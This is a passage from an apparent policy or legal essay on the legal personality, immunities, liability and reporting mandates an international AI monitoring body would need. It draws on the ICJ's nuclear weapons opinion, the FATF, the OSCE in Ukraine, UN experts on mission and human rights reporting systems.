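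Nobody can use this definition to prove that a body has legal personality, because the definition already requires it. Reinisch noted in the 2023 report for the International Law Commission that lawyers disagree about whether personality is part of what makes a body an international organisation or a consequence of being one. The safest course for anyone designing an AI monitor is to satisfy every theory by stating in the treaty that the body is meant to have personality and giving it organs that can act without asking each member.

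### The limits on a body's powers

Personality does not give an organisation the general powers of a state. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned this after its plenary, the World Health Assembly, asked the International Court of Justice about nuclear weapons in 1993. The question was whether their effects on health and the environment meant that using them in war would break international law, including WHO's constitution.

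In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused, by 11 votes to 3, to give the advisory opinion that the World Health Organization (WHO) had requested. A UN agency can request an opinion only if it is authorised to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question falls within the agency's activities. The Court found that WHO was authorised and that its question was legal, whatever the political motives behind it, but held that the question fell outside WHO's activities.

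WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, including the power to take all necessary action to attain its objective, the highest possible level of health for everyone. The International Court of Justice accepted that WHO could study the effects of nuclear weapons on health and prepare for their use. But it reasoned that those effects would be the same whether or not the use was legal, so WHO did not need to know about legality to do its work. WHO's supporters argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so the only way to protect health was to prevent one. The court answered that WHO could take only those preventive steps that fell within its functions.

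The judges called the underlying rule the "principle of speciality". States create an organisation for particular common interests, and those interests limit its powers. The judges confirmed that organisations have implied powers, but held that WHO's purposes did not make the one at issue necessary. Other parts of the UN dealt with disarmament and the use of force. On the same day, the Court did answer a broader question about nuclear weapons from the General Assembly.

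The three dissenting judges had a reasonable case. Judge Christopher Weeramantry pointed out that the world would turn to WHO for help after a nuclear attack, and thought states' legal duties to protect health were plainly WHO's concern. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the majority had misread the question, which he took to concern only breaches of international law that would also breach WHO's constitution. Still, WHO's own legal counsel had repeatedly warned the Assembly that the request was outside its competence.

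An AI body whose mandate is only to report can describe effects, but it would need a further mandate to rule on legality. For example, a body tasked with assessing research on AI's capabilities and risks can publish evidence that a model helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, but it can't rule that the government that allowed the model's release broke international law.

Such a body would have some implied powers. It could presumably hire experts, buy computing time and sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer willing to share test results, because it would struggle to write a good report otherwise. Whether it could demand access is much more doubtful. Supporters could make a strong factual case that access is essential, since companies hold most of the important information and a report without it would be worthless. But the judges in 1949 relied on a duty to assist the UN that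 its members had already accepted. A reporting mandate that imposes no duty to supply information gives judges little basis for implying a right of access, especially if governments deliberately left that duty out.

Practice can widen a mandate. The International Law Commission counts an organisation's "established practice" as part of that organisation's rules, and NATO told the Commission that its own basic rule of deciding by consensus came from practice alone. If an AI body sent governments a questionnaire every year and they all answered it, they might eventually struggle to object that the body had no authority to ask. But this takes years and depends on the members' acceptance. In the nuclear weapons case, the judges looked for a practice that would support WHO's request and found none.

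### What treaties provide

Article 104 of the UN Charter gives the UN the legal capacity it needs in the territory of each member, and Article 105 adds the necessary privileges and immunities. Article XV of the IAEA Statute combines the two and leaves the details to separate agreements between the agency and its members. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does much the same for the convention's own organisation, but extends the protection to any place under a member's jurisdiction or control. An annex to the convention sets out special immunities for inspectors at work. None of these provisions mentions international personality, but Article 4 of the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, states that the court has international legal personality and grants it legal capacity in a separate sentence.

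The two sentences in the Rome Statute have different legal effects. International personality allows a body to deal with states under international law, while domestic legal capacity allows it to rent an office, open a bank account and sue a supplier under a country's own law. According to the Commission, a clause like Article 104 is meant to make members recognise the organisation in their national legal systems. Italy's highest civil court took the same view in 1999. It held that a treaty duty to recognise an organisation's personality, together with the law implementing that duty, gave the organisation personality only in national law. Judge Hackworth had read Article 104 more broadly in 1949, treating it as part of the basis for the UN's international claims.

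A body can therefore have one kind of legal status without the other. For example, a monitor without domestic capacity might sign a treaty with Kenya, yet a court in Nairobi might not recognise it as a tenant. In some countries, including the United Kingdom, courts generally do not apply a treaty until legislation implements it, so members may have to pass a law as well as ratify the treaty.

An AI treaty could copy the Rome Statute's two sentences on legal personality. This would take the founders almost no effort and would prevent an argument later. A treaty without such a clause can still create a legal person, so WAICO's status does not depend on whether its agreement contains one.

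### One monitor, five tasks

Suppose an AI monitor created by treaty wants to check the training run in the earlier example. The monitor has to sign an access agreement with the government that declared the run and lease a secure laboratory nearby. It must also shield its inspectors from lawsuits, keep the company's secrets and take responsibility for any leak.

| Task | What the monitor mainly needs | Who is liable if something goes wrong |
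|---|---|---|
| Sign the access agreement | International personality | Whichever party breaks it: the monitor or the host state |
| Lease the laboratory | Domestic legal capacity | The monitor, as tenant |
| Shield inspectors from lawsuits | Immunity under a treaty | The monitor for official acts; inspectors for private ones |
| Hold company secrets | Immunity for its files, and confidentiality rules | The monitor, if it fails to protect them |
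| Answer for a leak | International personality towards the state; domestic capacity and a contract towards the company | The monitor; its members only in special cases |

The access agreement is a treaty, so the monitor can sign it in its own name only if it has international legal personality. If the government then turned the inspectors away, the monitor could protest and negotiate on its own behalf. It could go to arbitration only if the government had agreed to this, preferably in the access agreement.

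A monitoring body does not need international legal personality to sign a lease, since an ordinary company can sign one. But if the body stopped paying rent, a local court might refuse to hear the landlord's case on grounds of immunity, so a careful landlord would insist on an arbitration clause.

The inspectors need immunity because the AI company or a hostile local official could otherwise stop an inspection with a lawsuit. For example, if an inspector reported that the site was drawing more power than the declared chips need, the company could sue the inspector for defamation. Immunity for official acts would block that suit, but it would not cover a car accident on a private trip. Inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention have immunities close to a diplomat's while they carry out their duties, and these can cover more than official acts.

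Legal personality may not bring immunity. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee had left it to a later commentary to address whether organisations have immunity under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. A monitor that wants immunity should get it in writing from every country where its inspectors will work.

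A monitor's files might include a company's secrets, such as its model's design or test results. Immunity helps protect these secrets, because without it a rival could ask a court to order the monitor to hand over its files. The UN's archives are inviolable for similar reasons. Immunity protects files only from courts and police, so the monitor also needs encryption, limits on who may read the files, and penalties for staff who break the rules.

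Suppose a staff member carelessly sends the model's design to a competitor. Under the Commission's articles, an organisation is responsible for its own breaches of international law, and the acts of its agents count as its own. The Commission defines an agent as anyone through whom the organisation acts, whether or not it pays or permanently employs them, so an outside company that ran tests for the monitor could also be its agent. If the staff member had sold the design for private profit, the monitor could argue that this was not an official act, but it might still be responsible for guarding the file badly.

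The host state could claim for the leak under the access agreement. The company is not a party to that agreement, so it would need a contract with the monitor that promised confidentiality and allowed arbitration. Company lawyers would probably look closely at the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose confidentiality annex provides that the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. The Director-General can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. These measures may satisfy a chemical manufacturer, but an AI developer that could lose its main advantage in one leak has good reason to ask for compensation.

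The member states would normally owe the company nothing. The Commission's articles make a member responsible for an organisation's act in special cases, for example if it accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. Britain's House of Lords decided in 1989 that creditors could not recover the Council's debts from its members.

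The monitor's structure also affects who is liable for leaks. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a treaty organisation with a separate facility for evaluating the most advanced models. The facility would have its own protocol and voting rules but would remain accountable to the governing council. The parent organisation would be liable for the facility's leaks unless the protocol made the facility a separate legal person. If it did, a company might have to claim against a small laboratory with few assets.

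### Does personality weaken accountability?

Critics have good reason to worry about immunity. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. The UN had promised in its 1946 convention to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but the court held that its immunity did not depend on keeping that promise.

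*Vacuum assumption in international organizations law* criticises the law more broadly for being built around the relationship between an organisation and its member states, as if nobody outside that relationship existed. An AI monitor would affect many outsiders, including developers and their customers. It is also uncertain which rules the monitor would have to obey. Daugirdas points out that the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have not joined some treaties whose obligations many scholars think bind them, and that their charters do not clearly impose these obligations either. Anyone who thinks the obligations apply needs another legal basis for them.

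Abolishing the monitor's personality would make this worse. As Higgins notes, a body without distinct legal personality cannot itself be legally liable, even for obligations somebody undertook in its name. Instead of having a single defendant, the company whose design leaked would have to pursue individual officials or dozens of governments, many of which would claim immunity of their own.

An organisation that is immune from legal process may still owe compensation. The Court held in 1999 that these are separate matters, and that the UN may have to bear responsibility for damage its agents cause. This is correct in law but does little to help someone who cannot find a forum in which to claim. The difficulty, as Commission member Oyarzabal (2026) put it, is to give effect both to an organisation's immunity and to private parties' right of access to justice.

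Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, states are to respect immunity, and organisations that have it should try to settle disputes with private parties. These organisations must also provide suitable and effective ways of doing so, such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal, which must not amount to a denial of justice. Fife explained that the drafters also wanted people to take account of inequality between the parties, whichever side is stronger. This would be relevant to AI because a leading developer may have far more money and lawyers than the body that inspects it.

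The guidelines are recommendations, and their drafters did not want them to guarantee that every dispute is settled. The guidelines would not have forced the UN to pay anyone in Haiti. An AI treaty could go further by requiring the monitor to accept binding arbitration of claims over leaks and to waive an inspector's immunity when that immunity would obstruct justice without protecting the monitor's work. Companies would then have less reason to resist inspection. The founders would also have to provide money for awards. If arbitrators awarded a developer $400 million and the monitor had a budget of $50 million a year, the developer would collect little without insurance or a guarantee from the member states.

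## What can a body do without legal personality?

A body without legal personality can set standards, evaluate countries and publish lists of those that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which leads international efforts against money laundering, does all three under a document that creates no legal obligations. Sending staff into the field is much harder for such a body, as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found in Ukraine. Some bodies avoid the problem by incorporating under national law or by working inside an organisation that has legal personality.

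### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 with one short paragraph in a summit declaration. They intended it as a temporary working group to study how criminals used banks to launder money. Ministers kept renewing its mandate, then made it open-ended from 2020, so the FATF became a standing body without a treaty.

The FATF's current founding instrument, the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". It lists 36 countries and territories as members, including the United States and China, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Members meet at least three times a year in a plenary that decides by consensus. They fund the secretariat, which the OECD provides at its Paris headquarters. The OECD has legal personality, so it can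 sign contracts that the FATF cannot.

De Vido (2015), in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, classes the FATF among "soft organizations". It resembles an international organisation in most respects. It adopts documents in its own name, and ministers had never rejected any of them. But De Vido thought it unclear whether such a body could be held responsible for breaking international law, and no international court had considered the question.

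### From evaluation to listing

The FATF sets its standards in 40 Recommendations, which cover, for example, how banks identify the real owner of an account. Members commit to applying them and to undergoing peer reviews, called mutual evaluations. Nine regional bodies run similar reviews, and the FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the whole network.

A country's turn comes roughly once a decade. A team of experts from other governments and international organisations first compares its laws with the Recommendations. The gaps they find help them decide what to investigate when they visit. They then write a draft report, the government comments on it, and the plenary discusses the text before the FATF publishes it. A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. It puts more weight on whether a country's system works in practice, according to Lagarda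 and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*

If the results are bad enough, the plenary can put the country on one of two lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates, and the FATF monitors them more closely until they do. The black list is for countries that have not done enough to fix serious weaknesses. In October 2026 it consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. At that month's meeting, the FATF also removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and warned Vietnam about its slow progress.

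The FATF decides by consensus, but a member does not seem able to veto its own listing. The FATF grey-listed two of its members, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

The FATF cannot give orders to a bank, so its lists take effect through national authorities. Any legal duty on a bank comes from its own country's law, so the FATF can manage without legal powers of its own. It calls on governments to make their banks close the correspondent accounts through which they and North Korean banks pay each other. It does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. On 30 October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions to consider the new lists when reviewing their policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

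### Does listing cost a country money?

The best-known estimate of how FATF grey-listing affects capital flows comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. It covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. It estimates that capital inflows fell sharply around the time of listing, by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%).

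Such estimates are difficult because the FATF lists countries for problems that may themselves put investors off. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing. Then they ran an ordinary regression with every variable that either search had kept. Without the second search, lasso might have discarded a variable that strongly predicts listing but only weakly predicts inflows, and omitting it could have biased the result.

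The estimate falls from 7.6% to 4.8% when the period around the announcement is shortened from three quarters on either side to one. It is also based on a small number of episodes, since listings made up just 0.7% of the observations.

Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect than Kida and Paetzold did, with banking and capital inflows falling by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter, and the newer estimate implies a loss of $325 million to $650 million. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from adjustments that banks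 had already made during the evaluation. When a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Kudrle's 2009 study of 38 tax havens, which Kida and Paetzold review, found little systematic change in bank flows. A more recent test with a fuller record of listings found no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One explanation is that banks already screen customers against many other lists and buy detailed risk profiles from specialist companies, so they learn little from the FATF's lists.

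FATF listing seems most likely to cause a modest average loss, mainly in emerging economies that depend on foreign banks, but the evidence is weaker than the FATF's reputation suggests. That reputation may be enough to make governments comply, since a finance minister who has heard that listing could cost 7.6% of GDP will probably act before economists settle the matter. But Iran has been under FATF countermeasures for years and still has not carried out most of its 2016 action plan.

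### The OSCE in Ukraine

The OSCE has 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. It has a permanent headquarters, staff, a regular budget and field offices, but according to the OSCE's *Status under international law*, it has no legal status under international law. Its decisions bind its members politically but not legally.

The OSCE's members have had many chances to give it legal personality. In 1993 Russia proposed making what was then a conference an international organisation, but the other states did not agree. They settled for a decision on legal capacity and immunities that each state would implement itself, and only a quarter have done so. When they renamed the conference an "organization" from 1995, they stated that its status had not changed. A draft convention on the OSCE's legal personality has existed since 2007, and a working group discussed it two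 or three times a year until 2022. The states disagree partly over whether the OSCE also needs a charter.

Under the objective theory of personality, the OSCE is arguably a legal person anyway, because its organs act separately from its members. This argument is not much help to an official who has to convince a bank or customs office of the OSCE's legal status.

In March 2014 all 57 OSCE states agreed to send monitors to Ukraine. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a panel of eminent persons reported the following year that the mission could not open bank accounts, sign contracts, issue number plates for its vehicles or import equipment, some of it "vital for security". Armed groups had also abducted eight monitors and held them incommunicado. The panel urged the states to give the OSCE legal personality.

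The mission closed in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. That April, Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk detained three of its local staff, Vadym Golda, Maxim Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov. By September they had opened what the OSCE (2022) called "so-called 'legal proceedings'" against two of them. The men were still detained more than two years after their arrest, according to the UK Government's *Russia must end the unlawful detention of our OSCE colleagues in Ukraine*. Vindobona's *OSCE Condemns Intimidation and Detention of OSCE Staff in Donetsk and Luhansk* reported that the OSCE maintained staff kept their immunity for official acts after the mission closed. In ULAG's *OSCE staff members joint letter*, the men's current and former colleagues wrote that mission staff had worked with explicit guarantees of that immunity.

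The OSCE can still offer functional protection. Völkerrechtsblog's *The OSCE Caught Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes this as staying in touch with detained officials, following their trials, paying for legal help and negotiating their release. It is separate from immunity, which would prevent a trial.

The OSCE's unclear legal status explains only some of these problems. It led fairly directly to the difficulties with bank accounts and imports, but not to the abductions and detentions. A treaty is unlikely to deter people who seize monitors in a war zone, and Russia had itself agreed to the mission's mandate. A convention would have given the OSCE a stronger legal case and perhaps more diplomatic support, but it might not have freed anyone. The mission still operated for eight years, so monitors can work without clear legal status, though they have to improvise arrangements and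 the people involved face greater risk.

### Incorporating under national law

A body can avoid some of these problems by becoming a legal person in one country. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to look for weak points in the world's financial system. Its charter, like the FATF's mandate, creates no legal rights or obligations. In January 2013 the FSB became a non-profit association under Swiss law, based in Basel, where the Bank for International Settlements hosts its secretariat. This did not require its members, mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, to negotiate a treaty. The FSB monitors its members partly through peer reviews, and De Vido notes that it learned from the FATF when designing these reviews.

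A Swiss association can sign contracts, own property, employ people and go to court. Its creditors can normally claim only against its own assets, not those of its members. But its legal status comes from Swiss law, so it has no automatic immunity, a court can order it to hand over documents, and an agreement it signs with a foreign government is normally a contract, not a treaty.

Governments can choose to grant more. The International Committee of the Red Cross is also a Swiss association, and many states have given its staff immunities by agreement. But the Committee had a long wartime record and a role under the Geneva Conventions before most of those agreements, and a new AI monitor would have neither.

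### Borrowing a parent's personality

A subsidiary organ, such as a UN committee, does not need legal personality, because its parent can sign agreements and rent rooms for it. Members of a UN committee may also receive UN immunity. Under Section 22 of the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, experts on missions for the UN are immune from arrest. Nobody can sue them over what they say, write or do as part of the mission, even after it ends, and their papers are inviolable.

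In two opinions, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained who qualifies. Its *Advisory Opinion of 15 December 1989* concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian member of a UN human rights body. In 1985, the body asked him to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania later claimed he was too ill to write it, but Mazilu told the UN he was well enough to do so and to travel to Geneva. The UN published his report in July 1989.

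The judges held unanimously that Section 22 applied to Mazilu. They looked at the nature of his task rather than his administrative position, so an expert could be paid or unpaid, with or without a contract, and did not have to travel. Mazilu represented no government and was not a UN official, but he was doing independent research for the UN. He could therefore claim immunity even against his own country, Romania. The only exception is where the expert's country has made a valid reservation to Section 22, a formal statement excluding or limiting its effect. The judges declined to rule on his health, because the UN was entitled to decide whether to keep him.

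The ICJ's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) dealt with a UN expert's immunity for public statements. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges. After he gave an interview to a legal magazine in 1995, several plaintiffs sued him for defamation in Malaysia. The UN Secretary-General had concluded that Cumaraswamy was speaking as part of his mission, and the judges agreed by 14 votes to 1.

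Malaysia objected that the Secretary-General did not have exclusive authority to decide this question. The ICJ called his role "pivotal" and held that national courts must give his view the greatest weight and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. Malaysia had accepted through the 1946 convention that the court's opinion would be decisive. Romania had opted out of that clause, so the court's earlier opinion did not bind it.

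Members of the UN's AI panel are very likely experts on mission under the Mazilu test, because they serve in a personal capacity and summarise research for the UN without being its employees. They would keep that status until their terms end on 11 February 2029 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). If the panel's report described a company's model as dangerous and the company sued a panel member, the Secretary-General could assert that member's immunity.

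Reservations are a smaller problem than they seem, even though the nominees included two people from the United States and one from Mexico, the two countries the judges named as having reservations about experts. Mexico's reservation still leaves its nationals immune from arrest and from lawsuits over official acts, and the American one concerns foreigners who abuse their right to live in the country.

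It is harder to tell when a panel member who also works for a university or company is speaking for the panel. Immunity would cover a member's criticism of a developer in the annual report, but if the member repeated it in a paid lecture or on a rival company's website, protection would depend on the Secretary-General treating that as official work. The Secretary-General also has a duty to waive immunity where it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

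### What each arrangement could do for an AI monitor

The table shows which of the five tasks the imagined AI monitor could not perform under each arrangement. It assumes that the monitor has only the status in the column heading and no special agreement.

| Task | Political body with a host, like the FATF | Swiss association, like the FSB | UN subsidiary organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the access agreement | Non-binding memorandum, unless the host signs | Contract, not a treaty | Treaty signed by the UN |
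| Lease the laboratory | Through the host | Yes | Through the UN |
| Shield inspectors from lawsuits | Only if the host's immunity covers them | No | Yes, in states that have joined the 1946 convention |
| Hold company secrets | Depends on the host's protection | By contract, but courts can demand files | UN papers are inviolable |
| Answer for a leak | Unclear who is liable | Yes, up to its own assets | The UN, but its immunity blocks most lawsuits |

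An AI company would probably find the Swiss association easiest to sue and the UN organ hardest. It might still prefer to give its model's design to the UN organ, because a competitor could not get the files through a court order. The host arrangement is the weakest for protecting secrets and handling liability. The OECD agreed to provide the FATF with a secretariat, but it might not want to be liable for a leak that cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

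A body set up as a UN organ can do only what the UN's mandate and the resolution that created it allow, and the General Assembly can close it. Its inspectors would still need a government's permission to enter.

A monitor that only graded governments would need much less. If FATF-style assessors visited the country that declared 100,000 chips, they could ask whether its law requires companies to declare large training runs, and whether the regulator checks the declarations against electricity use. If the regulator had never done so, the assessors could publish a bad grade without seeing the company's code. But somebody would have to act on the grade, as banks are supposed to act on the FATF's lists. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and insurers are the obvious candidates, but none of them does so routinely yet.

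Reading the meter itself for ninety days is closer to the OSCE's work in Ukraine. The inspectors need equipment that can clear customs, a local bank account and protection from lawsuits over embarrassing figures. If they also check what the extra 50,000 chips are running, they need secure storage for what they learn. A friendly government could provide all of this informally, but it could also withdraw it as soon as the meter showed 225 megawatts.

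## Does a mandate to report change what states do?

A mandate to report probably changes what states do, but only modestly and in some countries. States that report to human rights bodies tend to improve their practices, and countries that the US government grades on human trafficking are more likely to outlaw it. But governments that already want to reform are also more willing to report, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The effect also depends heavily on how the founders write the mandate. The main reporting scheme for AI companies, the G7's Hiroshima framework, has few of the features that put pressure on governments elsewhere.

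### The choices in a mandate

Drafters of a reporting mandate must decide who supplies the facts, who assesses them and whether the assessors may use outside sources. They must also decide who approves the report, whether the body publishes it and whether the state must reply. Four long-running systems have made these choices differently.

| Choice | International Labour Organization (ILO) | UN human rights treaty bodies | World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews | UN climate panel (IPCC) |
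|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the facts? | Governments | Governments | The government and the WTO secretariat | Published research |
| Who assesses them? | 20 jurists, then a committee of governments, employers and workers | Independent experts | The secretariat, then other members | Scientists |
| Outside sources? | Yes, mainly unions and employers | Yes, including campaign groups | Yes | Yes, these are the main source |
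| Who approves the text? | Each committee approves its own | The experts | The secretariat, for its own report | Governments, line by line, for the summary |
| Public? | Yes, though technical comments appear only online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the state reply? | Yes | Yes | Other members expect answers | No, because no state is under review |

At the ILO, a government that ratifies a labour convention must report on it every three years if it is among the most important conventions, and every six years if it is a technical one. ITCILO's *Glossary*, from the ILO's training centre, describes how the reports are reviewed. Unions and employers can send their own comments. In November and December, the jurists on the Committee of Experts examine the reports, publish comments on serious problems and send technical questions directly to the government. The following June, the employers' and workers'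 groups choose cases from the experts' report, and a committee of the ILO's annual conference invites those governments to explain themselves.

A government cannot easily escape scrutiny by staying silent. The experts repeat their earlier comments and, if the government repeatedly fails to reply, may move a technical question into the published report. The government also automatically owes another report the next year, and the matter may come up at the conference, according to ITCILO.

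The experts' opinions are not binding, but they can shape the law. The ILO's 1948 convention on freedom of association does not mention strikes, yet the experts have long held that it protects the right to strike. According to *O direito de greve*, an article from the Brazilian institute CEBRI, employers' representatives have disputed this since 1989. They also deny that the experts have any authority to interpret conventions. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice agreed with the experts that the convention protects the right to strike. It did not treat their statements as proof of what the member states had agreed, although Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* reads the opinion as support for giving such statements weight.

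The UN human rights treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, each responsible for one treaty. A committee reads the government's report alongside "shadow reports" from campaign groups, questions officials in public, and publishes its conclusions and recommendations. If a government never submits a report, the committee can review the country anyway. Without this rule, the worst offenders could avoid review by not reporting.

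WTO reviews are gentler. The four largest traders are reviewed every three years, the next 16 every five, and most others every seven. The government describes its own trade policy, and the WTO's secretariat writes a separate report on its own responsibility. Other members then send written questions and discuss both reports over two days. Under the WTO's founding agreement, members may not use the reviews to enforce obligations or settle disputes. Governments give the secretariat a good deal of help because their answers are not supposed to become evidence in a case against them.

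The IPCC does not judge whether any state keeps its promises. Its authors write long reports, which outside experts and governments review. Governments must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the authors make sure that it still matches the full report. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The approval requirement therefore kept some findings that would have embarrassed governments out of the summary.

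### One full round of monitoring

GREVIO, the group of independent experts under the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention on violence against women, published its first evaluation of Ukraine on 4 September 2026. In its announcement of the report, *Ukraine* (2026), the Council of Europe highlighted the country's measures to protect women despite the difficulties caused by Russia's war.

A first evaluation covers the whole convention and starts with a questionnaire, which the government answers in a written report. Women's organisations and national human rights bodies can send GREVIO their own accounts. GREVIO's experts normally then visit the country to meet officials and people who work with victims. GREVIO sends a draft to the government, considers its comments and adopts the final text. The government cannot veto the report, but the Council of Europe publishes the government's comments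 alongside it.

GREVIO also uses different verbs to show how urgent its recommendations are. It "urges" a government to act when a law or policy needs immediate change to comply with the convention, and uses "strongly encourages", "encourages" and "invites" for less pressing matters. A minister can therefore quickly pick out the most serious of several dozen suggestions.

The experts' report then goes to the Committee of the Parties, where other governments can put political pressure on Ukraine. The committee can recommend that Ukraine carry out GREVIO's conclusions and set a date for it to report back, usually three years later.

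The convention took effect for Ukraine on 1 November 2022, so the first report took three years and ten months. If the governments adopted their recommendations in December 2026 and allowed the usual three years, Ukraine's reply would be due in December 2029. This pace may suit reforms of police training or women's shelters, but an AI monitor with the same procedure would describe models that nobody used any more. Fifteen consecutive ninety-day training runs would fit into the time that the first report took. The monitor would need either much shorter rounds or a separate duty to report important events as they happen.

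### Late reports and late readers

Reporting systems can fail because the monitor falls behind, as well as because governments do not report. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls*, citing the UN human rights office, says that the UN committee on discrimination against women had 33 reports waiting for review in May 2025, while only ten states were overdue with their periodic reports. The committee has usually reviewed about eight countries in each of its three yearly sessions. At that rate, clearing the queue would take 16 months, or two years if one session were cancelled each year, even if no new reports arrived.

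The UN's cash shortage has made this worse. Gómez Rodríguez (2026), in *The UN Human Rights System is Running out of Money*, counts 30 weeks of cancelled treaty-body sessions and 46 postponed country reviews. In 2026 the UN also shortened the sessions of five committees by a week or more, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*. A government that submitted a frank report on time may therefore wait years for an answer, and the officials who wrote the report may have left their posts by then.

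The United Nations has reported that the committee chairs have considered a fixed eight-year calendar of reviews. States would know their dates well in advance, but full reviews would be half as frequent as under a four-year cycle. The ILO is also changing its system and plans to introduce reports grouped by theme, according to ITCILO's *The Future of Reporting*. Founders of an AI monitor often argue about whether companies and governments would send it information, but they should also budget for enough staff to read it.

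### Do states that report behave better?

Creamer and Simmons (2019) tested this with the UN Convention against Torture. They compared data on the reports that states had sent to the treaty's committee with how widespread torture was in each country. Torture was less widespread where governments had taken part in the reporting process.

The effect of reporting is hard to measure because governments choose whether to report. Suppose 100 states have joined a treaty and half of them want to reduce torture. Forty of the willing states submit reports, but only ten of the unwilling ones do. Suppose also that reporting has no effect, and that 60% of willing states and 20% of unwilling states reduce torture whether they report or not. Among the 50 states that reported, 26 would improve (24 willing and two unwilling), or 52%. Among the 50 that did not, 14 would improve (six willing and eight unwilling),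 or 28%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 24 percentage points and might wrongly attribute it to reporting.

Researchers can control for a country's wealth or how democratic it is, but a government's willingness to reform is hard to measure. Creamer and Simmons therefore also looked for the steps by which a report might have an effect. They found that campaign groups wrote shadow reports, newspapers covered the reviews, and legislators took up the subject. A reform-minded government might encourage all of this too, so the evidence does not rule out selection. But it makes it more likely that the reviews themselves contributed, since a review with no effect would be unlikely to come up in newspapers and parliamentary debates.

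Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, describe four ways reporting could change what states do. Officials may come to accept the treaty's values, a government may learn and build capacity, people at home may organise around the review, and the committee may clarify the law. Only domestic organising requires a free press or independent campaign groups. An autocracy could therefore still improve a little, for example if its officials had to collect prison statistics for the first time and found something that worried them.

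For human trafficking, the selection problem is different because the United States decides which countries take part, rather than the countries themselves. Since 2001 the State Department has published an annual report that grades countries on their efforts against trafficking. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons tracked when each country made trafficking a crime. Countries were more likely to do so once they were in the report, and more likely still if the State Department had put them on a watch list. The first report covered only 82 countries and later ones many more, so the researchers could compare countries already in the report with those not yet in it.

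This removes the problem of volunteers, but others remain. American officials at first included countries with a known and significant number of victims, and those countries may have faced other pressure to legislate. A country with the lowest grade can also lose some American aid, so part of what looks like embarrassment may be fear of losing money. Finally, the outcome measured is whether a country passed a law, which a government can do without arresting any traffickers.

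The study of trafficking therefore handles selection better, while the study of torture measures something closer to what people care about. Both suggest a real effect, but neither is a good basis for predicting its size in another field. The UN's cash crisis could eventually provide a better test. If the UN postponed 46 reviews mainly for lack of money, those countries did not choose to miss them. Researchers could compare them with similar countries whose reviews went ahead, although they would have to check that the UN had not postponed the more difficult cases first.

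### The Hiroshima framework

The AI scheme closest to these systems covers companies and other organisations, not states. In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima Process. It then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

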